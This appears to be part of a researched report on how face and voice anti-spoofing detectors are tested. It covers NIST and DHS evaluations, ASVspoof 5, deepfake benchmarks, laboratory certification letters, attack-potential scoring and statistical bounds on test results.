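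The 99.9% in the paper's abstract comes from the best network in the last row. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that training on the combined data solved the problem of generalisation, but they measured accuracy on each collection after training on all five. A test of generalisation would leave the tested collection out of the training data. Their result does show that one network can learn five collections at once, which is useful to developers who can collect samples of the attacks they expect.

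Other choices may have made the test easier. The paper calls its splits "subject-disjoint", but the detailed procedure only keeps frames from the same video together. There were only six silicone masks, and the same mask could appear in both training and testing. The group also discarded pictures with low scores for sharpness, contrast and brightness, and sharpened the rest. A bank's customers, however, will send some blurred selfies.

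Detectors don't always fail this badly on a new collection. Among the results that Kuznetsov and colleagues cite, a small network by Shinde and others had an average error of 0.3% when trained and tested on 3DMAD, and 14.5% when trained on Replay-Attack and tested on 3DMAD. Khairnar and others trained on Replay-Attack and tested on NUAA, an older collection of photo attacks, and then did the reverse. The average error was only about 2.3% in either direction. Moving from one set of photos to another may be easier than moving from photos and screens to masks, but the studies used different networks and procedures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

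A cross-dataset test usually changes the camera, the room, the people and the attack species together, so the fall from 99% to 52% doesn't show how much a new species alone would reduce performance. To measure that, a tester would keep the equipment the same and leave one species out of the training data. Marcel noted that networks called vision transformers performed better on unseen attacks than older convolutional networks, but concluded in 2025 that detecting face presentation attacks "is not a solved problem".

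### NIST's test with withheld images

The 2023 NIST evaluation of passive face-spoofing detectors tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers. Ngan and colleagues kept the test set of about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones on NIST's own computers so that developers couldn't train on it. The attacks fell into nine publicly documented types. Developers could have prepared for any of them, but NIST did not say beforehand which it would use. Afterwards it named the types that several developers could detect and kept the others secret.

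The secrecy was not quite complete, because each developer could submit two algorithms and received a report card after each one finished. Developers could therefore use the first algorithm's results to improve the second, but they still got far less feedback than a public collection gives.

All 82 algorithms tried to detect impersonation, and 27 also tried to detect evasion. The table shows the share of attacks that the best and tenth-best algorithms missed on each type, with thresholds set for a BPCER of 1%:

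| Attack type | Impersonation, best | Impersonation, tenth | Evasion, best | Evasion, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 51% |
| Printed photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 6% | 83% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 5% | 68% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | not tested | 0% | 51% |
| Type 1 | 7% | 47% | 13% | 55% |
| Type 2 | not tested | not tested | 12% | 64% |
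| Type 4 | 13% | 59% | 62% | 90% |
| Type 5 | not tested | not tested | 0% | 82% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 14% | 84% |
| Type 9 | not tested | not tested | 5.2% | 41% |

Every algorithm did badly on Types 1 and 4. The best evasion detector for Type 4 missed 62% of attacks. An operator could lower the miss rate to 1% by changing the threshold, but even the best algorithm then rejected 19% of genuine pictures. For Type 1, the best algorithm rejected 15% at the same miss rate. Type 2 also looks difficult, though NIST had only 105 images of it.

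On Type 5, by contrast, Kakao Brain's two algorithms missed 0% and 2% of attacks, while the next best missed 34%. Software can evidently detect this attack from an ordinary picture, but most developers had not trained theirs to do so. High error rates across the field therefore don't prove that an attack is undetectable. A buyer can learn little about a particular product from how well products in general handle an attack.

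The best figures in the table also come from different algorithms. Stcon-001 missed none of the 207 silicone masks used for impersonation, but it was not among the ten best on Type 7, so it missed roughly 42% or more of those attacks. NIST found that adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single one on every impersonation type and most evasion types. A bank could also combine algorithms, though the gain may be smaller on new attacks because NIST picked from algorithms that had done well on the same images.

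Video helped some algorithms and not others. NIST compared 538 genuine and 79 forged videos with still pictures from the same sessions. At a BPCER of 1%, the share of attacks that idrnd-001 missed fell from 5% to 3% with video, while kakao-001's rose from 1% to 4%. Each change amounts to only two or three attacks.

NIST also compared false rejections of genuine users by race and sex. The results varied by algorithm, but no group consistently had more false rejections.

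### ASVspoof 5

The voice benchmark ASVspoof 5 tests detectors on attacks that are not in the training data. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) built it from audiobook readings that volunteers recorded with various microphones, because earlier editions had relied on recordings of about 100 speakers in an echo-free chamber.

| Set | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Forged recordings | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
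| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation, Track 1 | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |
| Evaluation, Track 2 | 737 | 100,708 | 395,924 | 16 |

No speaker or attack appears in more than one of the training, development and evaluation sets, but half of the sixteen evaluation attacks either modify a system from the development set or use the same synthesis design as one. Attack A23, for instance, is the development set's A09 with an added filter.

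The organisers and outside contributors made the attacks in four steps:

1. One group of contributors built speech synthesisers, and the organisers used the output to train stand-in detectors.
2. A second group cloned voices, submitted the clones to these detectors and to a stand-in speaker verifier, and tuned their own systems to do better.
3. The second group then used the tuned systems to clone the voices of the speakers in the development and evaluation sets.
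4. For seven of the evaluation attacks, they added adversarial filters. One filter, Malafide, makes a fake more likely to pass a spoofing detector. The other, Malacopula, makes it more likely to match the victim's voice.

All of these are transfer attacks on an entrant's detector, since the contributors tuned them against the stand-ins instead.

Track 1 tests a detector alone, in a scenario where someone posts a fake recording to social media. Track 2 tests detection and speaker verification together, in a scenario where the attacker feeds fake speech straight into a telephone line. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the organisers' data. In the open condition, they could also use other data and pre-trained speech models, provided that nothing overlapped with the evaluation set. The main score for each track was a detection cost function, and the organisers also gave an equal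 error rate (EER) for Track 1. The medians below leave out the organisers' own systems:

| Track and condition | Measure | Entries | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1, closed | EER | 31 | 8.6% | 24% |
| Track 1, open | EER | 34 | 2.6% | 6.7% |
| Track 2, closed | Minimum a-DCF | 12 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Track 2, open | Minimum a-DCF | 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

For comparison, a speaker verifier with no spoofing detector had an a-DCF of 0.69. Most of the best open entries used models pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled audio to learn general features of speech. The closed results suggest that eight known attacks are too few to learn from without such pretraining.

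Many entries would have been useless at the threshold the organisers fixed in advance. The winner of the open condition in Track 1 had a minimum cost of 0.075 but an actual cost of 1.0, the same as a detector that accepts every recording. Thirteen of the other 33 open entries also had an actual cost of exactly 1.0. Wang and colleagues explain that the top systems produced scores between 0 and 1, while the fixed threshold assumed log-likelihood ratios, which can be negative or positive. The high actual costs were therefore partly due to mismatched scales. The organisers had encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios but didn't require them.

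Converting the scores properly helps, but the conversion may not suit new attacks. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, fitted the conversion on the development set. For its stronger detector, the conversion lowered the actual cost from 0.121 to 0.047 on that set and from 0.417 to 0.224 on the evaluation set. After conversion, the actual cost was still almost five times as high on the evaluation set, where both the attacks and the audio compression were new.

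Error rates vary widely across the sixteen attacks. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an EER of 3.60% for its detector on ASVspoof 5, with results for single attacks ranging from 0.48% to 7.74%. The hardest attack used YourTTS, a synthesis design that the development set also contains. Compression mattered less, with the EER between 2.88% and 3.49% for ten of the compression conditions and 4.48% for the harshest. On another benchmark, SpoofCeleb, the same system had an EER of 0.03%, less than a hundredth of its EER on ASVspoof 5.

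The adversarial filters made detection harder for many systems. Wang, Delgado and colleagues' second *ASVspoof 5* paper (2026), an analysis of 53 teams' results, found that performance fell under adversarial attacks and under compression by neural networks. The system in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) performed poorly on six of the seven filtered attacks, and also on MaryTTS, a much older synthesiser.

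By November 2026 the best detectors were making far fewer errors on the benchmark. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* reports an EER less than one-eighteenth of the best challenge entry's, or below 0.15%. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the recordings for 15 of the 16 attacks, including those with either filter. It was weaker on one synthesis attack and on recordings that had been compressed twice.

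This is a large improvement against the attacks of 2024. It doesn't show how the detector would perform against a filter optimised to fool it in 2026, because the filters in the recordings predate the detector. The challenge entrants also had less access to the evaluation data. They could test systems on a subset up to four times a day, but in the final phase they could submit only once on the full set.

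Even limited practice on an earlier evaluation set can mislead a team about how its system will do on the final one. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), which describes a team's entry to the later WildSpoof voice challenge, reports that the system did notably worse on the final set than on the evaluation set before it. The team suspected harder or unfamiliar conditions but could not check this without the final set's labels.

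### Deepfakes collected from real circulation

The benchmarks above contain forgeries that researchers made or commissioned. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead contains media that people had encountered online and suspected of being fake. Most came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service popular with journalists, and from posts on X. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

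The group tested nine open-source detectors as their developers had released them. The table shows the highest and lowest results for each medium.

| Medium | Detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
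| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The paper reports average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although its table implies about 41% for video. A detector whose score fell 48% from a perfect 1 would score 0.52, and could barely tell real from fake, since guessing gives 0.5.

Chandra and colleagues then trained the same detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. The best accuracy rose to 75% for video and 86% for audio. The training and test data again came from the same collection, so these results may overstate how well the retrained detectors would do on future deepfakes.

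Commercial detectors did better without that training. The group tested 22 models from seven companies, none of which had seen the test data. The best were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images, and missed 23%, 16% and 29% of the fakes respectively. No model reached 90%, the accuracy the group thought a trained analyst should achieve because its own labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items.

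The audio figure is probably too high. When the labellers could not trace a clip to a reliable source, they marked it as fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. Some labels therefore depend on the same kind of product that the group was testing. But people mostly submitted items they couldn't judge for themselves, which lowers the accuracies by making the collection harder than an ordinary sample of social media. The accuracies don't predict how a detector would do on everything a platform receives.

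Attackers could easily exploit some of the failures. Background music reduced the retrained audio detectors' accuracy by about 18%, mainly because they missed more fakes. The video detectors did poorly when a clip mixed real and fake faces or when the forger had altered something other than a face. Retraining did not fix either problem. Many other errors had no cause that a person could see or hear.

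The first results also understated what open methods could do. In the original test, the simplest image method labelled every picture fake after further training, which gave an accuracy of 63%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, trained it with better settings and reached 81%, one percentage point below the best commercial detector. Part of the gap between open and commercial detectors therefore came from poor tuning.

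Tests on newer collections have revealed similar weaknesses. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews several of these collections. Leading detectors' performance fell towards chance on Chameleon, a set of generated images that had deceived people. Simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors on a benchmark from the identity-verification company Sumsub. Researchers have also begun to assemble collections of more than a million clips from commercial video generators.

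These collections are better evidence about spoofing on social media than about spoofing used to open bank accounts. The makers of a political deepfake want to convince viewers and may never have tested it against a detector. A fraudster opening an account has to get past a camera check, a spoofing detector and a face matcher, usually within a few minutes, and he learns whether he succeeded.

### Recorded attacks and live attackers

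Failing a benchmark is stronger evidence than passing it, because an attacker can always use a type of attack that the benchmark leaves out. Results for each attack type are most useful to developers deciding what to fix and buyers deciding what to rule out.

A benchmark ranks detectors fairly on its own recordings, but the ranking may not hold on others. Kuznetsov and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy among four networks when they tested them across collections. AASIST, which had been among the best voice detectors on earlier ASVspoof data, had an equal error rate of 29% on ASVspoof 5, even after the organisers retrained it for the new challenge.

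When attacks are recorded in advance, the attacker can't respond to the detector being tested by moving closer to the camera, dimming the lights, trying again after a rejection or adapting to a new defence.

Benchmarks also leave out much of the path from the camera to the decision. In the NIST test, a fixed colour camera had photographed cooperative people with neutral expressions near the centre of the frame, and the algorithms received the finished files. In use, a phone app chooses the frame, asks the customer to move, compresses the picture and sometimes reads other sensors, and any of these steps can make the detector more or less accurate. The attacks in ASVspoof 5 likewise never pass from a loudspeaker through the air to a microphone. Testing those steps requires people to present attacks to the complete product in conditions close to real use.

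## Laboratory certification of anti-spoofing products

Staff at test laboratories attack finished products by hand, usually because the vendor has ordered the test. If the product passes, the laboratory or a certification body issues a statement that the vendor can show to customers. Banks often ask for one before they buy.

### One product test, from contract to letter

In January and February 2026, iBeta, a laboratory in Colorado, tested Deepsight, a face spoofing detector from Incode Technologies. iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes the procedure. The contract set the difficulty at Level 3, the highest that iBeta offers. The test covered only the detector, so a mask had to pass as a living face but didn't have to match an enrolled person, as a fake must when iBeta tests complete systems.

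The laboratory first recorded that it was testing version 1.0 of the Android app on a Samsung Galaxy S23 and version 1.0 of the iPhone app on an iPhone 16, both connected to the same cloud software.

iBeta then chose the attack species. Clients can't choose them, as iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) explains, because the laboratory has to decide independently which attacks are relevant to each product. The laboratory's method page, iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, adds that it keeps the selection as uniform as possible between vendors. If a product asks users to smile or blink, the testers make fakes that can do so.

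The faces belong to volunteers, who pose for photos or sit for a cast. A criminal would often have to work from worse material, so cooperative volunteers make the test harder for the product. The testing standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) supports this choice by recommending that a security evaluation assume an attacker who always uses the best possible fake.

For each species of attack instrument, the testers alternated one genuine presentation with three attacks. They stopped after 150 attacks and 50 genuine presentations, or after 56 hours. The phone displayed "Success" or a reason for rejection, such as "Face mask detected", so the testers could learn from each failure. They made 900 attacks across three species and two phones, and none succeeded.

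iBeta wrote a full report for the vendor and a short letter for the public. The letter gives the APCER as 0%, but for the BPCER it refers readers to the full report. A reader of the letter knows only that the BPCER was within iBeta's limit for Level 3, which is 10%. A detector that rejected one honest customer in a hundred and a detector that rejected one in eleven could have identical letters.

### What a letter covers

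A conformance letter applies to one version of a product. iBeta warns buyers that older and newer versions may not conform, and ISO notes that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. But vendors update apps far more often than they pay for tests. VU Security, which sells identity checks, has a Level 2 letter from December 2021 on iBeta's public list. Its next letter is from April 2026, when the company asked for a partial retest to confirm that its product still conformed. iBeta's *VU Security Levels 1 and 2 Retest Confirmation Letter* (2026) lists two phones, a recent Samsung and a Redmi Note 10 running Android 11, but a bank's customers use many more models.

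A product's letters for different levels can also cover different versions. iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2025) covers version 2.4.2 of Iris ID's FacePAD algorithm, while iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2025), issued five months later, covers version 2.5.3. The first test used simple fakes, and the second used only more elaborate ones. Neither letter shows that version 2.5.3 still stops the simple fakes. It probably does, but retraining a detector to catch masks can make it worse at catching photos.

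The public list contains only passes that vendors agreed to publish, so it doesn't show how many products failed or how often a vendor tried before passing. The number of attempts matters because a weak product can pass by luck. A species of mask that works 1% of the time has about a 22% chance of failing in all 150 tries, so a vendor who could submit the same product five times would have a 71% chance of at least one clean result against it. The letter looks the same whether a vendor passed this way or deserved the pass by fixing the product after each failure.

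### Pass marks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test a detector and report the results, but it sets no maximum error rate. A product therefore can't be "certified to ISO 30107-3", although vendors' advertisements may suggest otherwise. iBeta used the word "certification" until March 2019, when the US government's laboratory accreditation programme corrected it during an audit. It now uses "compliance" or "conformance" in its letters.

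The three levels and their pass marks are iBeta's own:

| Level | Typical fakes | Testers' experience | Time per species | Highest attack success rate | Highest BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Photos, paper masks, videos on a screen | None | 8 hours | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | Silicone, latex or resin masks | At least one earlier test | 2–4 days | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | Hyper-realistic masks with special settings and accessories | At least ten earlier tests, plus 16 hours of research | 7 days | 5% | 10% |

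Materials for a fake can cost up to $30 at Level 1 and $300 at Level 2. The limit on attack success loosens as the attacks become harder. If iBeta applies the 5% limit for Level 3 to each species, a product can pass after seven of 150 masks have fooled it. The true success rate of such masks could then be almost 9%, by the same 95% confidence bound used for zero successes. A published letter that reports a 0% attack success rate is therefore much better evidence than the word "passed" alone.

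Other laboratories use the same level numbers for different amounts of testing. Biometric Update's *Oz Forensics passes Level 3 biometric PAD evaluation by BixeLab* (2026) describes a Level 3 test by BixeLab, an Australian laboratory, that consisted of 100 attacks and 50 genuine transactions. Oz Forensics passed with no errors. That supports an upper bound of 3.0% on the success rate of those attacks taken together, compared with 0.33% for the 900 attacks in Deepsight's test. BixeLab warns that people often compare Level 3 results outside the conditions of the test, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*.

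The FIDO Alliance issues certificates based on tests run by laboratories it has accredited. It has separate programmes for biometric sign-in on a device and for face checks against an identity document. Version 4.1 of its requirements, from January 2025, prescribes 14 species of attack for both programmes, six easier and eight harder, with 15 test subjects. At ten attacks per subject for each species, that makes 150 attacks per species and 2,100 in total.

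The whole system in a sign-in product may accept at most 15% of attacks at the lower levels and 7% at the higher ones. Face checks against a document must meet two limits, 7% for each species of attack and 4% across all species. The per-species limit stops a vendor from hiding one effective attack in a good average. The limits have tightened since a January 2018 draft, which required only that most species stay below 20% and every species below 50%.

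The two programmes are hard to rank because FIDO's limits look lenient compared with iBeta's, but its tests cover more. A product that accepts one photo in 900 tries would fail iBeta's Level 1 and could still pass FIDO's test. FIDO tests more than twice as many species, includes harder masks in every test, and also measures how often the product accepts strangers and rejects its owner. iBeta describes the FIDO route as the more rigorous of the two.

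A persistent attacker can still have a good chance of fooling a FIDO-certified product. The FIDO requirements mention that a device may allow five complete sign-in attempts before it asks for a PIN. If each attempt is independent, a mask with a 7% chance of success per attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a mask with a 15% chance per attempt has a 56% chance.

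In a FIDO test, the vendor sets the decision threshold, which then stays fixed, and lists the ways manufacturers may build the component into their devices. If those include phones with different thicknesses of glass, the vendor must supply samples across the range, and FIDO's staff must approve which ones the laboratory tests. The test therefore covers some of the variety of real devices, unlike a letter about two phones.

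### Scoring how hard an attack is

Some attack will fool almost any product, so evaluators need a rule for which successes count. They use attack potential, a points score for the effort an attack takes. The method comes from smartcard security evaluations. ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO, 2020) includes example calculations for presentation attacks. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (ISO, 2024), a draft for the planned standard ISO/IEC 25456, gives full tables of points for injection attacks.

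The draft scores each attack twice, once for working out how to do it and once for repeating it under real conditions. Suppose an attacker spends three weeks finding out how to replace the camera's pictures inside a bank's app. He uses a rooted phone, one on which he has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. He then injects a deepfake that he made from the victim's photos on social media. An evaluator might score the attack as follows:

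| Criterion | Working it out | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 to 25 working days | 6 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 2 | Specialised | 4 |
| Access to the product | Easy | 0 | Moderate, needs tuning | 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | Easy | 0 | Easy | 0 |
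| Supervision | None | 0 | None | 0 |
| Total | | 13 | | 11 |

The attack's total is 24 points. In the draft, an attack with 10 to 19 points is "basic", 20 to 29 "enhanced basic", 30 to 39 "moderate" or "substantial", and 40 or more "high". To pass at the Substantial level, a product must resist every attack with up to 39 points, so it fails if this attack works.

Now suppose the same attack required experts in several fields, custom-made hardware, more than 25 days to work out and up to a week to repeat. It would score 21 points for the first phase and 20 for the second, a total of 41. At that score it would no longer count at the Substantial level, so the product would pass even though the evaluators had broken in. The draft calls such a weakness a residual risk.

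An attack's score can fall after the test. If someone turned the 41-point attack into software that a single expert could adapt, it might score only the 24 points in the table. The certified product would be just as vulnerable as before, but it would now fail the same test. David Yambay, a standards specialist at iBeta, says in Biometric Update's sponsored post *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) that the system is "a little bit future proof" because the weights can come down as technology advances. Lowering the weights helps future tests, but it doesn't update certificates that a laboratory has already issued.

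The score also depends on where the operator uses the product. A trained employee who watches the session remotely adds five points, two for the first phase and three for the second. An attack that scores 36 points against an unattended app would therefore score 41 against a supervised one. A pass that relied on those five points would be little evidence that the same software resists attacks when unattended.

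### Tests for injection attacks

The European specification CEN/TS 18099 is the main basis for injection tests today. ISO is using it as the starting document for ISO/IEC 25456, which it plans to publish in 2027. Yambay expects the two to have much in common but says many details are still under discussion.

Under the 2024 draft, the evaluator starts with a security target, a document that describes the product, what it protects, which attacks the test will consider and how the product defends itself. The developer may write it, but the evaluator must check that it leaves out no existing threat and also try some attacks it doesn't list.

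At the Substantial level, the evaluator spends 25 working days and tries at least ten species of forged material, such as replayed videos or deepfakes made with one program. The evaluator must try to inject them by at least two methods, such as a virtual camera and a phone emulator. At the High level, the minimums rise to 15 species, three methods and 30 days. iBeta's plans for that level include altering the operating system of an Android phone so that the app receives a video file instead of the camera feed. The laboratory gives the product credit for stopping an attack even if an ordinary security measure stops it rather than the spoofing detector.

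The pass rule differs from the one for masks. A product fails if an attack within the level succeeds and the evaluator can reproduce it at least once. No APCER is required, and according to the draft, finding a reproducible attack doesn't take a very large number of injections. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025) attributes the difference to how two professions test: biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, whereas IT security testers ask "did I get in or not?"

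The draft does use statistics to measure how often a product rejects honest users. The laboratory must run at least 300 genuine transactions, and the share wrongly rejected must agree with the figure in the security target. ISO recommends a maximum of 15%.

Vendors don't always use the same number for the same level. In one version of a November 2025 announcement, the identity-checking company iProov (2025) said it had passed CEN/TS 18099 at "Level 4 (High)". In another version, it gave the level for the same test as "Level 2 (High)". The ISO draft puts High at Level 3. Buyers should therefore rely on the level's name rather than its number and ask for the laboratory's report, which the developer may keep private.

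### What 900 failed attacks establish

In 2026, BixeLab reported on a test of how well WebCapture, a product of the French company Idemia Public Security, resists injection attacks. According to Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, the laboratory made 900 attempts on version 3.38 on Android and macOS devices, using ten types of attack, including deepfakes, face swaps, replays, morphs and animated avatars. None of the attempts succeeded, and the software wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine transactions (0.67%). It passed at the Substantial level.

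If the 900 attempts were independent, the upper bound on their success rate at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/900) ≈ 0.33%

This bound applies to an attacker who picks among the ten species in the same proportions as the laboratory did. A real attacker would look for the one that works best. Biometric Update doesn't report how BixeLab divided the attempts, but an even split would give each species 90, and then the bound for any one species is:

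1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 3.3%

To have 95% confidence in all ten bounds at once, each has to rise to 5.7%. If the laboratory also split each species evenly between Android and macOS, the bound for one species on one platform would be 6.4%, even without that correction. An uneven split would raise the bound for some species, to 15% with only 18 attempts.

A deepfake method that works once in 50 tries would have about a one-in-six chance of failing 90 times in a row. Such a method would be a serious threat to a bank that receives a few hundred applications a day. The result shows that no species in the test works often, but one could still work occasionally.

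The same calculation for iBeta's letters shows how little the total number of attacks reveals by itself:

| Product and test | Attacks | Species | Bound, all attacks pooled | Bound for each species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris ID FacePAD 2.4.2, iBeta Level 1 | 900 | 6 | 0.33% | 2.0% |
| Iris ID FacePAD 2.5.3, iBeta Level 2 | 750 | 5 | 0.40% | 2.0% |
| Incode Deepsight 1.0, iBeta Level 3 | 900 | 3 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
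| Idemia WebCapture 3.38, BixeLab injection test | 900 | 10 | 0.33% | 3.3% if split evenly |

No attack succeeded in any of these tests. Three of them have the same pooled bound, but the bound for a single species varies by a factor of more than three. Testing more species weakens each species' bound but covers more of what an attacker might try, so the last row isn't the worst result. The Deepsight figure combines both phones, and the figure for each phone separately is 2.0%.

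All the bounds in the table assume independent attempts. This assumption is a particular problem for injected files, because an injected video can be identical each time, while a tester never holds up a mask in quite the same way twice. If nothing else in the session changes, the detector may give the same result each time, so nine injections of one video could provide no more evidence than one. Random challenges or varied timing would make the repeats more informative.

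### Samples of noise and samples of attacks

Randomized smoothing, which certifies a model by taking a vote over noisy copies of an input, uses the same binomial bound. Its samples support a much stronger conclusion because the developer chooses the noise distribution and draws every copy independently from it. With a noise level of σ = 0.5, 900 unanimous votes show with 95% confidence that the winning class would get at least 99.67% of all possible votes. The smoothing formula converts this bound into a certified radius of 1.36. The proof covers every change smaller than that radius, including changes designed by an attacker.

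No such proof lets a laboratory extend its results to masks it didn't test. Its 900 attempts are a sample of the attacks its own staff can make with their skills, budget and time. Nobody knows the distribution of real attacks, which also changes as criminals find out what works. ISO points out that it may be impossible to find a representative set of species.

A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let *B* be the upper bound on the success rate of any species in the test, and let *u* be the share of real attacks that use something else. In the worst case, every attack of the second kind succeeds, so:

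real success rate ≤ (1 − *u*)*B* + *u*

If criminals use only the ten tested species, the limit is the 5.7% bound from the Idemia test. It rises to 15% if one attack in ten uses another method, and to 53% if half do. These limits also assume that criminals make the tested species no better than the laboratory did. More attempts would reduce *B* but not *u*, so beyond a certain point a laboratory learns more by adding a species than by retesting the ones it has.

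With smoothing, *u* is zero as long as the change stays within the certified radius. Masks and deepfakes differ from a genuine selfie by far more than that radius, so this result doesn't cover them. A bank that wants to know how well a product resists masks has to rely on the laboratory's sample, for which *u* is unknown.

### Rules that call for test evidence

Several sets of rules give vendors a reason to pay for these tests. US federal agencies follow NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines, SP 800-63, last revised in 2025 (revision 4). The part on identity proofing, SP 800-63A, specifies independent evaluation of biometrics, according to Biometric Update's report from the conference where Schuckers and Allgrove spoke. FIDO has adapted version 5.0 of its requirements to the guidelines by requiring more subjects in the higher-level test for face checks and setting lower limits on how often a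 system may accept strangers or reject genuine users.

The NIST revision also introduced requirements for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against the NIST guidelines, has added corresponding criteria. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* places the NIST requirements in Section 3.14.

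In Europe, the main technical specification for identity proofing is ETSI TS 119 461, which the standards body ETSI revised in February 2025. National authorities have their own documents, such as the French cybersecurity agency's scheme for remote identity checks and its German counterpart's guideline TR-03147. The ISO draft cites all three as recognising the threat of injection. Yambay of iBeta, which sells tests against CEN/TS 18099, says that Europe is moving towards a deadline for vendors of injection detection to pass such a test, and that this is driving demand. He doesn't give the date.

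Android's compatibility rules sort a phone's fingerprint or face unlock into three classes, partly by how often spoofs succeed. The usual limits are 7% for Class 3, the strongest, and 20% for Class 2. Only Class 3 can unlock the cryptographic keys that banking apps use to approve payments, so a successful spoof of a Class 3 system can give a thief more access than a spoof of a lower class.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no error rate for spoofing. This requirement was originally due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so it would usually cover a system that searches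 a crowd for people on a watchlist but not a bank's selfie check.

Article 15 also lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must address where appropriate. The laboratory programmes give little evidence of resistance to them. The ISO draft's examples of injected material include replays, morphs, deepfakes and synthetic faces, but not noise optimised against the detector. A provider that passed such a test would still need separate experiments or proofs to show this resistance.

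## Government tests under simulated conditions of use

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested many vendors' products side by side, with hundreds of volunteers acting as customers, whereas the laboratories test one vendor's product at a time. The contractor SAIC ran the tests for DHS at the Maryland Test Facility, first in a 2024 demonstration called RIVTD and then in a 2025 "rally" called RIVR, whose results for spoofing detectors came out in 2026. DHS published the results under code names such as A2 for an active system and P9 for a passive one, and some vendors have since disclosed which entries were theirs.

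### How DHS ran the tests

Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that DHS chose six of the eight active systems that applied for its 2024 test and 15 of the 17 passive ones. DHS considers the chosen systems broadly representative of the state of the art. The 661 volunteers varied in age, race and skin tone. Those testing an active system used the working product on a phone, from the first instruction to the final decision. The passive systems processed pictures that the facility had already collected.

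This difference makes the two groups hard to compare. If a volunteer misreads an instruction or turns her head too slowly, an active system may reject her, and the rejection counts as an error. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* that the passive systems avoided such failures because staff had supervised the photography in good light.

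DHS asked for systems set to a BPCER of 1%. To meet its benchmarks, a system had to keep both BPCER and APCER below 3%. DHS also calculated each system's highest error rate on any phone and, for attacks, on any attack species. Active systems also had targets of an average transaction time under 30 seconds and a satisfaction rate above 90%.

Both series sorted attacks into three classes. Paravision (2026), a face-recognition company that took part in both, describes Class A as printouts and screen replays, Class B as masks or cut-out photos, and Class C as attacks that need specialised hardware or cost more.

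### Results of the 2024 demonstration

None of the active systems met the benchmark for genuine users. Their BPCERs ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, depending on the system and the phone. They did better against attacks, with ten of the 12 combinations of system and phone type meeting the benchmark for Class A and six meeting it for Classes B and C. Two of the six systems stopped every attack.

Two of the 15 passive systems also stopped every attack, but others did very badly. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the facility made more than 1,200 attacks and that one system accepted 88% of those using screens and printouts, which require no technical skill. The median system accepted 2% of the same attacks.

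The phone also affected the results. P9, a passive system from ID R&D, stopped every attack and met the BPCER benchmark on both Android phones but missed it on the iPhone 14, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*. The other passive system that stopped every attack missed the benchmark on all three phones.

Active systems wrongly rejected 20% of users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45. The difference was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and phone type. DHS found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone. Among the passive systems, only one or two of the 15 had a significant difference for any given group.

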